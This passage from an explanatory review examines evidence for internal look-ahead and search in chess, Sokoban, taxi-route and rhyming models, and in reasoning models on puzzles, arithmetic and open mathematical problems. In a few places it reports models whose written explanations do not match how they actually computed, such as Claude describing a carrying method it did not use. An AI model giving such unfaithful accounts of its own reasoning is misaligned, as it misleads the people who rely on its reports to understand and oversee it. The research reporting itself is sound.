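| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0 |

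By the usual formula for chess ratings, the version of Stockfish that supplied the training data would score about 91 per cent against the transformer. Search also added 440 rating points to the better of the two networks in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine that combines neural networks with search. The top engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from a separate list, as of April 2026, of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

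The most important qualification to "without search" is that the training data came from Stockfish, which does search. The network learned to approximate the results of billions of searches, so its strength doesn't show that anyone could have obtained this knowledge without searching. Ruoss and colleagues say that a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than its source, which limits what we can conclude from the result about superhuman prediction.

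The playing system also does a small amount of search, since it lists the legal moves, scores each one and picks the best, but it doesn't look at the opponent's replies. A version that output a move directly solved 66 per cent of puzzles, while a version of the same size that scored every move solved 83 per cent. But most of that gap appears to come from the much larger number of training examples available for scoring moves.

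Finally, Stockfish sometimes chose the network's move during the games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten. In a winning position, the network could therefore switch back and forth between plans without finishing the game. When all of its top five moves scored above 99 per cent, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed this, played its choice among the five. The network's input also didn't include earlier positions, so it needed another fix to avoid draws by repetition.

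The network might do some look-ahead of its own during a forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine its internal activity, but another team examined the internal activity of a similar network.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the part of Leela that picks moves, with Leela's search switched off, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). This part is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each square as a token. It tends to store information about a move at the squares involved, so researchers can look for a future move at the square where the piece would land.

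The researchers used 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its internal activity at the h4 square should affect that choice before any piece has moved.

They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network, then copied Leela's activity from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right answer as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent would. Even the most influential other square had a much smaller effect, excluding the square of the first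 move and the one they had changed.

They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move to that of the first. They set to zero the single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, that makes this connection. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the right move's probability from, say, 50 to 18 per cent or less. A probe identified the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

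This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network always looks ahead, because they chose difficult positions where it was likely to. They also followed only the best line of play. They didn't test whether the network compares that line with others, a process they say one might call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 positions in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. So a later move in one line affects the choice between the two first moves, as one would expect if the network were comparing the lines. Cruz also found weak effects from moves as far ahead as the player's fourth.

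Yet the mechanism partly resembles a set of rules. Which attention heads matter depends on whether the moves land on the same square and whether the line ends in checkmate. Cruz says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network. They identified the internal features that most affected each of its two highest-ranked moves. On average, only 7 per cent of the features were in both sets. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, switching off a feature for either move weakened later features for the same move by an average of 67 per cent, but those for the other move by only 2 per cent. The network therefore evaluates its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately.

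In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, a move that a program searching one move deep would have found. The network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and gave a pawn capture 36 per cent. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects one of White's own pawns, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91 per cent. That pawn had nothing to do with the checkmate, but detecting it made the network favour a more cautious move.

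Whether Leela's network searches depends on what counts as search. Every chess network ends by scoring the legal moves, but scoring options can't be enough, or a language model choosing its next token would be searching too. Leela's network also bases some of its scores on later moves in the same line. That is clearly look-ahead and may be a shallow, parallel form of search. But no one has shown that the network tries out a line, evaluates the resulting position and changes its choice because of that evaluation.

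### Right answers that the network discards

Look-ahead also doesn't always determine which move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity after each layer of the network studied by Jenner and colleagues into a choice of move. In many puzzles, a middle layer yielded the right move, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

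The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Activity at the square of the later move mattered, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But 87 per cent of the solutions required a sacrifice, and in most cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Its last layers increasingly favoured moves that kept its own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers altered the network's activity to give those threats less weight, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The same kind of change raised the success rate on an ordinary set of puzzles from 89 to 92 per cent.

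The researchers tried the forgotten puzzles on the search that had supplied Leela's training data. It put 93 per cent of its weight on the right move, so the training method wasn't at fault. They suggest that a preference for safety, which works well in ordinary games, carries over to rare positions where it works badly.

So this network contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics can override the look-ahead, much as unreliable components outweighed a sound one in the models that Rai and colleagues studied. Search would often correct the mistake, because in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles another part of the same network rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

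### Search made of small rules

The best evidence of search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Unlike the chess networks, the Sokoban networks learned from reward for solving puzzles and did not imitate a program that searches. They are also recurrent. The usual version has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal state to the next move.

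Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Before the player had moved, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and they improved when the researchers made the player wait for five steps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that in a related network the player often paused without being made to, and that its plan changed faster during the pauses.

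Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's plan to favour the long one. When they altered it at the last layer, the player took the long route in 99 per cent of cases, and the change succeeded in 81 per cent when the route was for a box. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 28 and 4 per cent of cases respectively. The network therefore acts on its plans. As evidence that it also evaluates them, they gave examples in which it started on an attractive route, met an obstacle and changed course.

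Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism in the network's weights. For each direction, the network has several grids of numbers covering the maze, and a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in that direction. The plan develops through a few local operations:

1. The network marks short pieces of route next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
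2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each piece by a square at a time, preferring to continue straight and turning when the way is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

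In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connection that lets routes suppress each other, and both routes remained active. When they made the patterns that extend routes 40 per cent stronger, a network trained on mazes 10 squares wide solved one 40 squares wide. They found the same main parts in four other networks trained separately.

The Sokoban network is searching, because it generates several routes, rejects those that fail and chooses among the rest. Each operation is a simple local rule, much like the rules in OthelloGPT, but the Sokoban network applies its rules repeatedly to a developing plan. Someone who looked at the rules one by one might have described them as a bag of heuristics.

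Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. The label describes the network's search better than its objective, because the network doesn't track route length even though training penalised every extra step. It usually takes a shorter route because that one connects first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one. It is also a small recurrent network trained on one game, so it shows that training can produce search, but not that training to predict text does.

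### A taxi driver's map

A language model's errors can suggest that it has no coherent picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". Their most accurate network, trained on random walks through the city, chose a valid turn 99 per cent of the time. But the map they reconstructed from its routes had so many impossible streets that it looked little like Manhattan. The network also did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map".

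In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a detailed map inside the same kind of network. For 99.6 per cent of the 4,516 intersections, they could tell from the network's activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To test whether the network also represents streets, they inserted the activity for one intersection, gave the network a turn to make, and checked which intersection's activity grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent.

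They also tested whether the network uses this map by changing its activity to represent the taxi as next to its destination. The network then chose the turn that would have finished the ride. This worked at least once for 99 per cent of intersections, which is a lenient standard, but random activity would rarely produce this result.

A separate part of the network acts as a compass that points from the taxi to its destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Without the compass, the network still produced legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

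Beckmann and colleagues argue that interference can make a network with a good map route a taxi down streets that don't exist. The network has to represent thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position is usually strong enough to dominate, but it weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. The signal for another intersection can then dominate and lead the network to suggest turns that are legal only there.

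That situation was rare in training, where rides typically started nine moves from the destination. In the test used to draw the map, the typical distance was 32. Even so, the network reached its destination in 81 per cent of these rides and made an illegal turn in only 8.5 per cent. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of error. The earlier study drew its map by overlaying all the routes, so a small share of bad rides was enough to fill it with false streets.

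Vafa and colleagues also tested their network on pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes, but theirs often didn't. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs, 94 of which failed the test, and in every one the network had located the taxi correctly after both routes. The failures came later, on long and unusual continuations.

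The second study explains the errors better, because changing the proposed cause removed most of them. The first study's warning still holds for anyone who depends on the routes, since even a good map is unreliable if the network uses it incorrectly under unusual conditions. Neither study found evidence that the network plans its routes ahead. It combines a rule that favours legal turns at its current position with one that favours turns towards the destination.

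Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it learned to predict their positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force of gravity on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the network had learned heuristics specific to its original task. This is evidence against a general model of gravity, but a good predictor of orbits doesn't need one, since Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

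In other tests, they found that networks tend to group together different situations that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi network too, alongside its detailed map. The grouping limits the damage from interference, because if the network mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at the wrong one is often legal at the right one too. Such grouping is therefore weak evidence that a network has no world model.

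### Choosing a rhyme before the line

The networks described so far in this section each learned a single game or task. For a general language model, the best-known evidence of look-ahead comes from rhyming verse. A model could write the second line of a couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested for look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it write rhyming poems. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". They then injected other words at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the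 injected word in 70 per cent of them. It usually wrote a different line to reach that word, so the planned ending also affected the words before it.

This meets the definition of look-ahead, but it isn't yet evidence of search, even though two candidates were active at once. A bag of heuristics could also activate several words that rhyme with "grab it" and select the one with the strongest activation. To show search, the researchers would have to find that the model evaluates the line each word would lead to and chooses a word on that basis.

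Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. The tracing method is informative for only about a quarter of prompts, and it leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. It also takes as given which words each attention head draws on, so it can't explain why the model gathers information from one word and not another. Taufeeque and colleagues add that each explanation holds only for the prompt that produced it, whereas an analysis of weights, like theirs, applies to every input.

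Several teams have since repeated the experiment on open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) could change the rhyme by altering features in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. To test whether the rest of the line had also changed to suit the new rhyme, they kept the words the model had written under the alteration, removed the alteration, and let the model finish the line. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The words it had already written evidently fitted the old rhyme about as well as the new one, so these models chose an ending in advance but did little to prepare for it. Claude seems to prepare more, possibly because it is larger.

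Studies disagree about how large a model has to be to plan a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from the model's activity at different points in the line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear signal at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it tested, and more in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The studies measured different things. A model can start to favour a rhyme partway through the line without having chosen it at the line break.

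The size of the effect is even harder to compare. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's intervention on much smaller models, using several readable substitutes, which supply the method's features. The measured effect varied by six orders of magnitude between substitutes, and the study attributes this to the substitutes rather than the models. A figure such as 70 per cent therefore depends on the substitute and the strength of injection as well as the model, so it isn't a general measure of how much a model plans.

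Rhyme may also be an unusually easy place to find plans. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), poems and nursery rhymes are common enough online for models to develop separate features for groups of rhyming words. The researchers looked for equally distinct features for types in computer code and for cooking, and found none. Models may still plan when they write code or recipes, but this method would miss those plans because it depends on such features.

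## Written reasoning: what changes when models can use their own steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes were visible only in its internal activity. A model that writes out its reasoning can also include candidates in the text, reread them and reject them. This changes what the whole system can do, even if each forward pass works exactly as before.

### How written steps help

Suppose a model has to find two numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91. If it must answer at once, it has to do this within the layers of one forward pass. If it can write first, it might put down "8 and 12 make 96, too high", and those words become part of the input to every later pass. It can't erase the failed guess, but later passes can attend to "too high", and the next attempt, 7 and 13, gives 91. Each pass only has to make a guess or carry out part of a small calculation.

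In Merrill and Sabharwal's theory, this is how written steps lift the limit that fixed depth imposes. But the steps a model writes don't necessarily record its computation. When Claude explained how it had added, it described carrying the 1, which didn't match the method it had used.

A user can get a model to write out its steps by asking for them. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also train a model to reason in writing, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries a problem several times, and the program marks the final answers, so nobody has to grade the individual steps. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely.

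The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, combined large-scale reinforcement learning with training on examples, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). They then distilled it by training smaller models to reproduce its reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) identifies this multi-stage training as the main difference between reasoning models and their predecessors. A prompted base model is still predicting text, whereas a model trained on checkable answers writes a step because similar steps tended to end in a right answer, whether or not a person would have written it.

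### The puzzles that reasoning models failed

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported criticism of these models (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested the models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

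"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but as they approached the size where they failed, they began to write less, even though they were mostly well below their output limits. This drop was largest in o3-mini.

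Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't learned general methods for solving such puzzles. The collapse alone is weak evidence for this, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the chance of at least one slip rises quickly, as it does in long multiplication. The figures in the table are based on independent slips that the model never corrects, and on an answer length of ten tokens per move.

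| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success if 99% of moves are right (%) | Success if 99.9% are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73 | 97 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.001 | 2 |

However, a constant chance of error on each move does not fit well with where Claude went wrong. It made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for 10, so a model following the standard procedure should get about as far in both puzzles.

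Putting the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. But the puzzle is a textbook exercise, so the models probably had the procedure already and failed in carrying it out.

Familiarity with a puzzle seems to matter too. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web.

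### What the replies changed

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by the model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point is that Shojaee and colleagues counted it as a failure when models did not solve versions of River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. A full answer would exceed the 64,000-token limit at about 13 disks. But Lawsen conceded that most models failed well short of that, before nine disks, and suggested that they misjudge how much room they have. Such a misjudgment wouldn't explain why they also made illegal moves.

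Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. They could evidently state the procedure, which they may have memorised, but this doesn't show that they could follow it. That may matter little in practice, since a model with access to a computer can run the program to generate all 32,767 moves.

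*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro while avoiding the output limit, by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials, the two copies broke no rules but moved disks back and forth without end.

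The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only solvable versions, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. That takes almost 200 crossings, so a long answer isn't enough to make such a model fail. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large version has an easy routine, where one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time, while the smaller versions have far fewer solutions.

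*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure on the Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning. With seven disks, the model made 22 correct moves, then lost track of where the disks were and put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. Its answer ended after 63 moves with a statement that the puzzle was finished. Six disks need 63 moves, but seven need 127.

Reasoning models from the first half of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a simple, well-known procedure in writing for a few hundred moves, and output limits and impossible puzzles don't explain this failure. This part of the original criticism still holds, but it is a much more limited problem than the "fundamental barriers" that Shojaee and colleagues thought current approaches might be meeting. They also acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning.

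### New procedures or better timing

Training on checkable answers might teach a model new procedures, or it might only teach the model when to use the ones it has. One way to find out is to let an ordinary model make many attempts, using as many tokens in total as the reasoning model, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. When Shojaee and colleagues did this, the two kinds of model performed about equally well on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, which suggests that the ordinary models already had the procedures they needed. But the reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and on medium-sized puzzles.

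In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models out of base models. They sorted the sentences written by nine reasoning models into between 5 and 15 kinds of step per model, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the corresponding base model towards taking that step when added to its activations.

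The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever its next token would have differed from the reasoning model's, a classifier taken from the reasoning model picked which vector to add. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two sets of models built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training of the reasoning model | Problems | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
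| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

On average, the vectors closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, and 11 per cent for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. For the reinforcement learning models, they added vectors at only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens, too few to spell out the answers. When they chose the kind of step at random, the vectors closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap, and when they used random vectors instead, the base model did worse than with no vectors at all.

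The base model gets considerable help in this experiment, however. The reasoning model runs alongside it, and the method intervenes exactly where the two disagree, so the "timing" includes information about where the base model is about to go wrong. Venhoff and colleagues also fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens. They acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models may reflect the method's limits, and they tested only mathematics.

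They call what the classifier captures a heuristic, and the term is accurate. If they are right, reinforcement learning adds rules about when to check or backtrack, on top of whatever mechanism produces each number.

### Carries inside the model and on the page

Addition is easier to study closely because the correct intermediate values are easy to work out. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers released copies from three stages of training: after it learned to imitate example answers, after training on which of two answers is better, and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

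Dalton could use probes to read the carries from the activity of the first and final versions about equally well, but controlling the carries was much harder. Dalton took pairs of sums that differed in the carry into one column and tried to swap that carry, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap gave the predicted answer for 1 of 64 pairs (1.6 per cent) in the first version and 8 of 64 (12.5 per cent) in the final one. Ordinary activation patching never gave the predicted answer.

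By the strict standard for an algorithm, Dalton didn't find a working carry in this model, and Baeumel and colleagues didn't find one in the units neurons of Llama3-8B either. The carry may be spread across the network or stored in a form that these methods miss.

Dalton gave each of the model's three versions the steps written by the others and asked for the answer. All three were more accurate with the final version's steps than with those of either earlier version, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. Later training had therefore improved the steps more than the ability to use them. But the steps may already contain the answer, and Dalton leaves open whether a model calculates from the steps or copies the answer.

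Writing steps raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 per cent. These figures cover only the sums for which the model finished its response both with and without steps. That excludes about a quarter of the sums, because the final version sometimes kept writing without end. The first version gained 5 percentage points, and the two gains did not differ significantly in a direct comparison.

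Dalton also blocked the model's attention to particular steps as it continued writing. Hiding the step that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step. Also hiding the step that produced the carry changed the final version's answers more often than hiding a random pair of steps. This suggests that the model uses the carries it writes and can recover one from nearby text if needed. But hiding both steps also disturbed other digits, so the loss of the carry may not fully explain the changed answers.

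The errors look more like those of heuristics than of column addition. Sums in which a carry runs through every column were the easiest, with 97 to 100 per cent correct. The hardest, at 66 to 74 per cent, were sums whose digits seem likely to cause a long chain of carries but don't. These should not be especially hard for a procedure that handles each column in turn. The easy sums may be familiar, since 9999 + 1 = 10000 was the only four-digit sum in the test that Dalton found in the data from these three stages. Column addition also produces the last digit first, yet accuracy fell from 86 to 57 per cent when the final version had to write its answers in that order, though on a different set of sums.

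### Two open problems

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n such pairs, and the best arrangement then known gave a count that grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. A refinement by the mathematician Will Sawin gives δ = 0.014.

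According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model, and no other system guided it through possible proof strategies. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper has no human authors, although one person ran the model and two others checked the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked the proof.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof, credited to an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space extends ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is a linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor. The model constructed an operator with no such subspace. In *GCY's audit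 of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three independent proof-checking programs, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so the build-up of errors that Dziri and colleagues predicted evidently doesn't prevent such results. It is no longer plausible that the complete systems' abilities have a low limit.

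We can infer little from a finished proof about the forward passes that produced it. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof succeed one time in a thousand, but it can recognise a correct proof. With 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding one. A model with a much more reliable method might write the same proof on its first attempt. Unreliable heuristics could therefore be enough to find a proof if the model checks its attempts well.

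The content of the unit distance proof does not settle the matter either. The proof applies known tools from algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The bag-of-heuristics account would predict new combinations of known patterns, but much of human mathematics fits that description too. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman also said that AI systems can pursue difficult lines of attack for longer than people can without being overwhelmed.

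### Searching on the page

Written reasoning often looks like search. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every candidate solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually wrote wrong solutions before a right one. On easy ones, it often found the right solution early, then proposed wrong ones. Its final answers to easy puzzles were still mostly right, which suggests that it was choosing among the candidates rather than just repeating the latest one.

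Larger problems offer similar examples. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an employee asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved claim about the zeros of a particular function. Claude failed to prove it, but in the process raised the known minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

If this is search, it can be inefficient. Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to problem framings it has already explored, which hinders it from trying others. Reasoning past a certain length could also make its answers worse. The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth had a similar problem.

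Some of the text may also have no effect on the answer. Dalton cites studies in which many written steps were unnecessary, though this was less true of difficult problems. A model could settle on an answer early and still write as if it were weighing alternatives. To show that the model is searching, an experimenter would have to change the written verdict on one option, say from "too high" to "correct", and see whether the model then chose that option.

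Where such verdicts do determine the choice, the whole system is searching, even if no single forward pass is. The Sokoban network also searched by repeatedly applying simple operations to a developing plan, but a language model has part of its plan in the text it writes.

These systems are an imperfect test of what prediction alone can achieve, because reinforcement learning has also shaped their steps to produce right answers. Venhoff and colleagues' findings make the difference between these systems and base models look smaller, since base models seem to have many of the steps already. A base model that imitated a mathematician trying out ideas could also be searching as it writes. But a model can't always write out steps before predicting, and published proofs rarely include the failed attempts behind them. A model that had to predict the next line of a new proof, with no room for notes,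 would have to do that work inside its forward passes or manage without it.

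## From heuristics to superhuman prediction without search: the argument tested

Some people think a model could manage without it. On their view, a model that predicted very difficult text would need only more of the narrow rules that researchers have already found in today's models. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models solve reasoning tasks with many narrow rules.
2. More training gives them more rules and more ways to combine them.
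3. With enough rules and combinations, a model could predict text better than any person.
4. So superhuman prediction doesn't require goal-directed search.

### The heuristics hypothesis

The fullest statement of this view is *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author defines a heuristic as a simple function that a network has learned from its training data and that a person could understand, such as a lookup or a logical operation. Each layer has many of these functions, and later layers use their outputs. The post proposes that this is a good model of everything a neural network computes, and that learning more heuristics and how to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The author was less confident about the second claim and later offered instead a forecast that all deep neural networks will work by heuristics for the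 next ten years, however powerful they become.

The post accepts that language models may search or plan, and suggests that they do so using heuristics. It therefore supports the first three steps of the four-step argument but not the conclusion.

The author also concedes that some versions of the hypothesis can't be falsified, because a large enough collection of simple functions can reproduce any computation. One reader thought this flaw was fatal. The post's main testable claim is that people will be able to understand a network once they have divided it into heuristics, but the reader objected that this doesn't follow, since a computer made of billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy. The author replied that the separate heuristics should at least be easier to understand than the original network. Another reader suggested making the hypothesis testable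 by adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others, but the author preferred to wait for more experiments.

The post defines "heuristic" much more broadly than usual. In column addition, "6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1" is a lookup, so it counts as a heuristic in the post even though the whole procedure is an algorithm. Under this definition, the first step of the argument is almost certainly true but uninformative. If a heuristic must be a rule that is only partly reliable, the first step is a much stronger claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Even the arithmetic neurons that gave the account its name can be read as parts of an algorithm.

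A discussion under the post shows that the two descriptions may differ little. One reader cited a study of shift ciphers like those McCoy and colleagues used. GPT-4 was unusually good at the common shift of 13, as one would expect from heuristics. It was also good at a shift of 1, which is rarer but takes fewer steps. The reader took this as a sign of real but noisy reasoning. The author answered that a model could have a rule that turns *a* into *b*, another that turns *b* into *c*, and a limited ability to chain them. The reader accepted this but pointed out that such a model would still have a general solution.

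### What failures to combine rules imply

Much of the evidence that models use narrow rules comes from their failures. GPT-3 learned to multiply numbers of familiar sizes but not larger ones, and models that knew two invented facts couldn't connect them in a single pass. These failures suggest that the models relied on heuristics because they lacked a general procedure. But they can also weaken the claim that heuristics would be enough for superhuman prediction, since a model that can't connect two facts can't reliably predict a sentence that depends on the connection.

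A model that improves greatly while still relying on the same kind of rules would be better evidence. The closest example so far is Llama3-70B, which multiplies much more accurately than Llama3-8B, apparently with a more refined version of the same mechanism.

In principle, 20 rules that each eliminate half of the remaining answers can together pick out one answer from about a million. But if each rule is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36 per cent of the time. The model would need either more reliable rules or enough overlapping rules for the correct ones to outweigh the mistakes.

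More training doesn't always supply the missing combinations. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through graphs (networks of connected points) without writing out any steps. They solved most of the problems that required planning three steps ahead, but their performance fell quickly as the routes got longer or branched more. On the longer routes, they learned a local heuristic but never learned the complete procedure. Larger models may do better, since Huang and colleagues found that size helps with rare and complex tasks. But the argument requires models both to learn more rules and to learn to combine them, and the first doesn't guarantee the second.

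### Text that is harder to predict than to write

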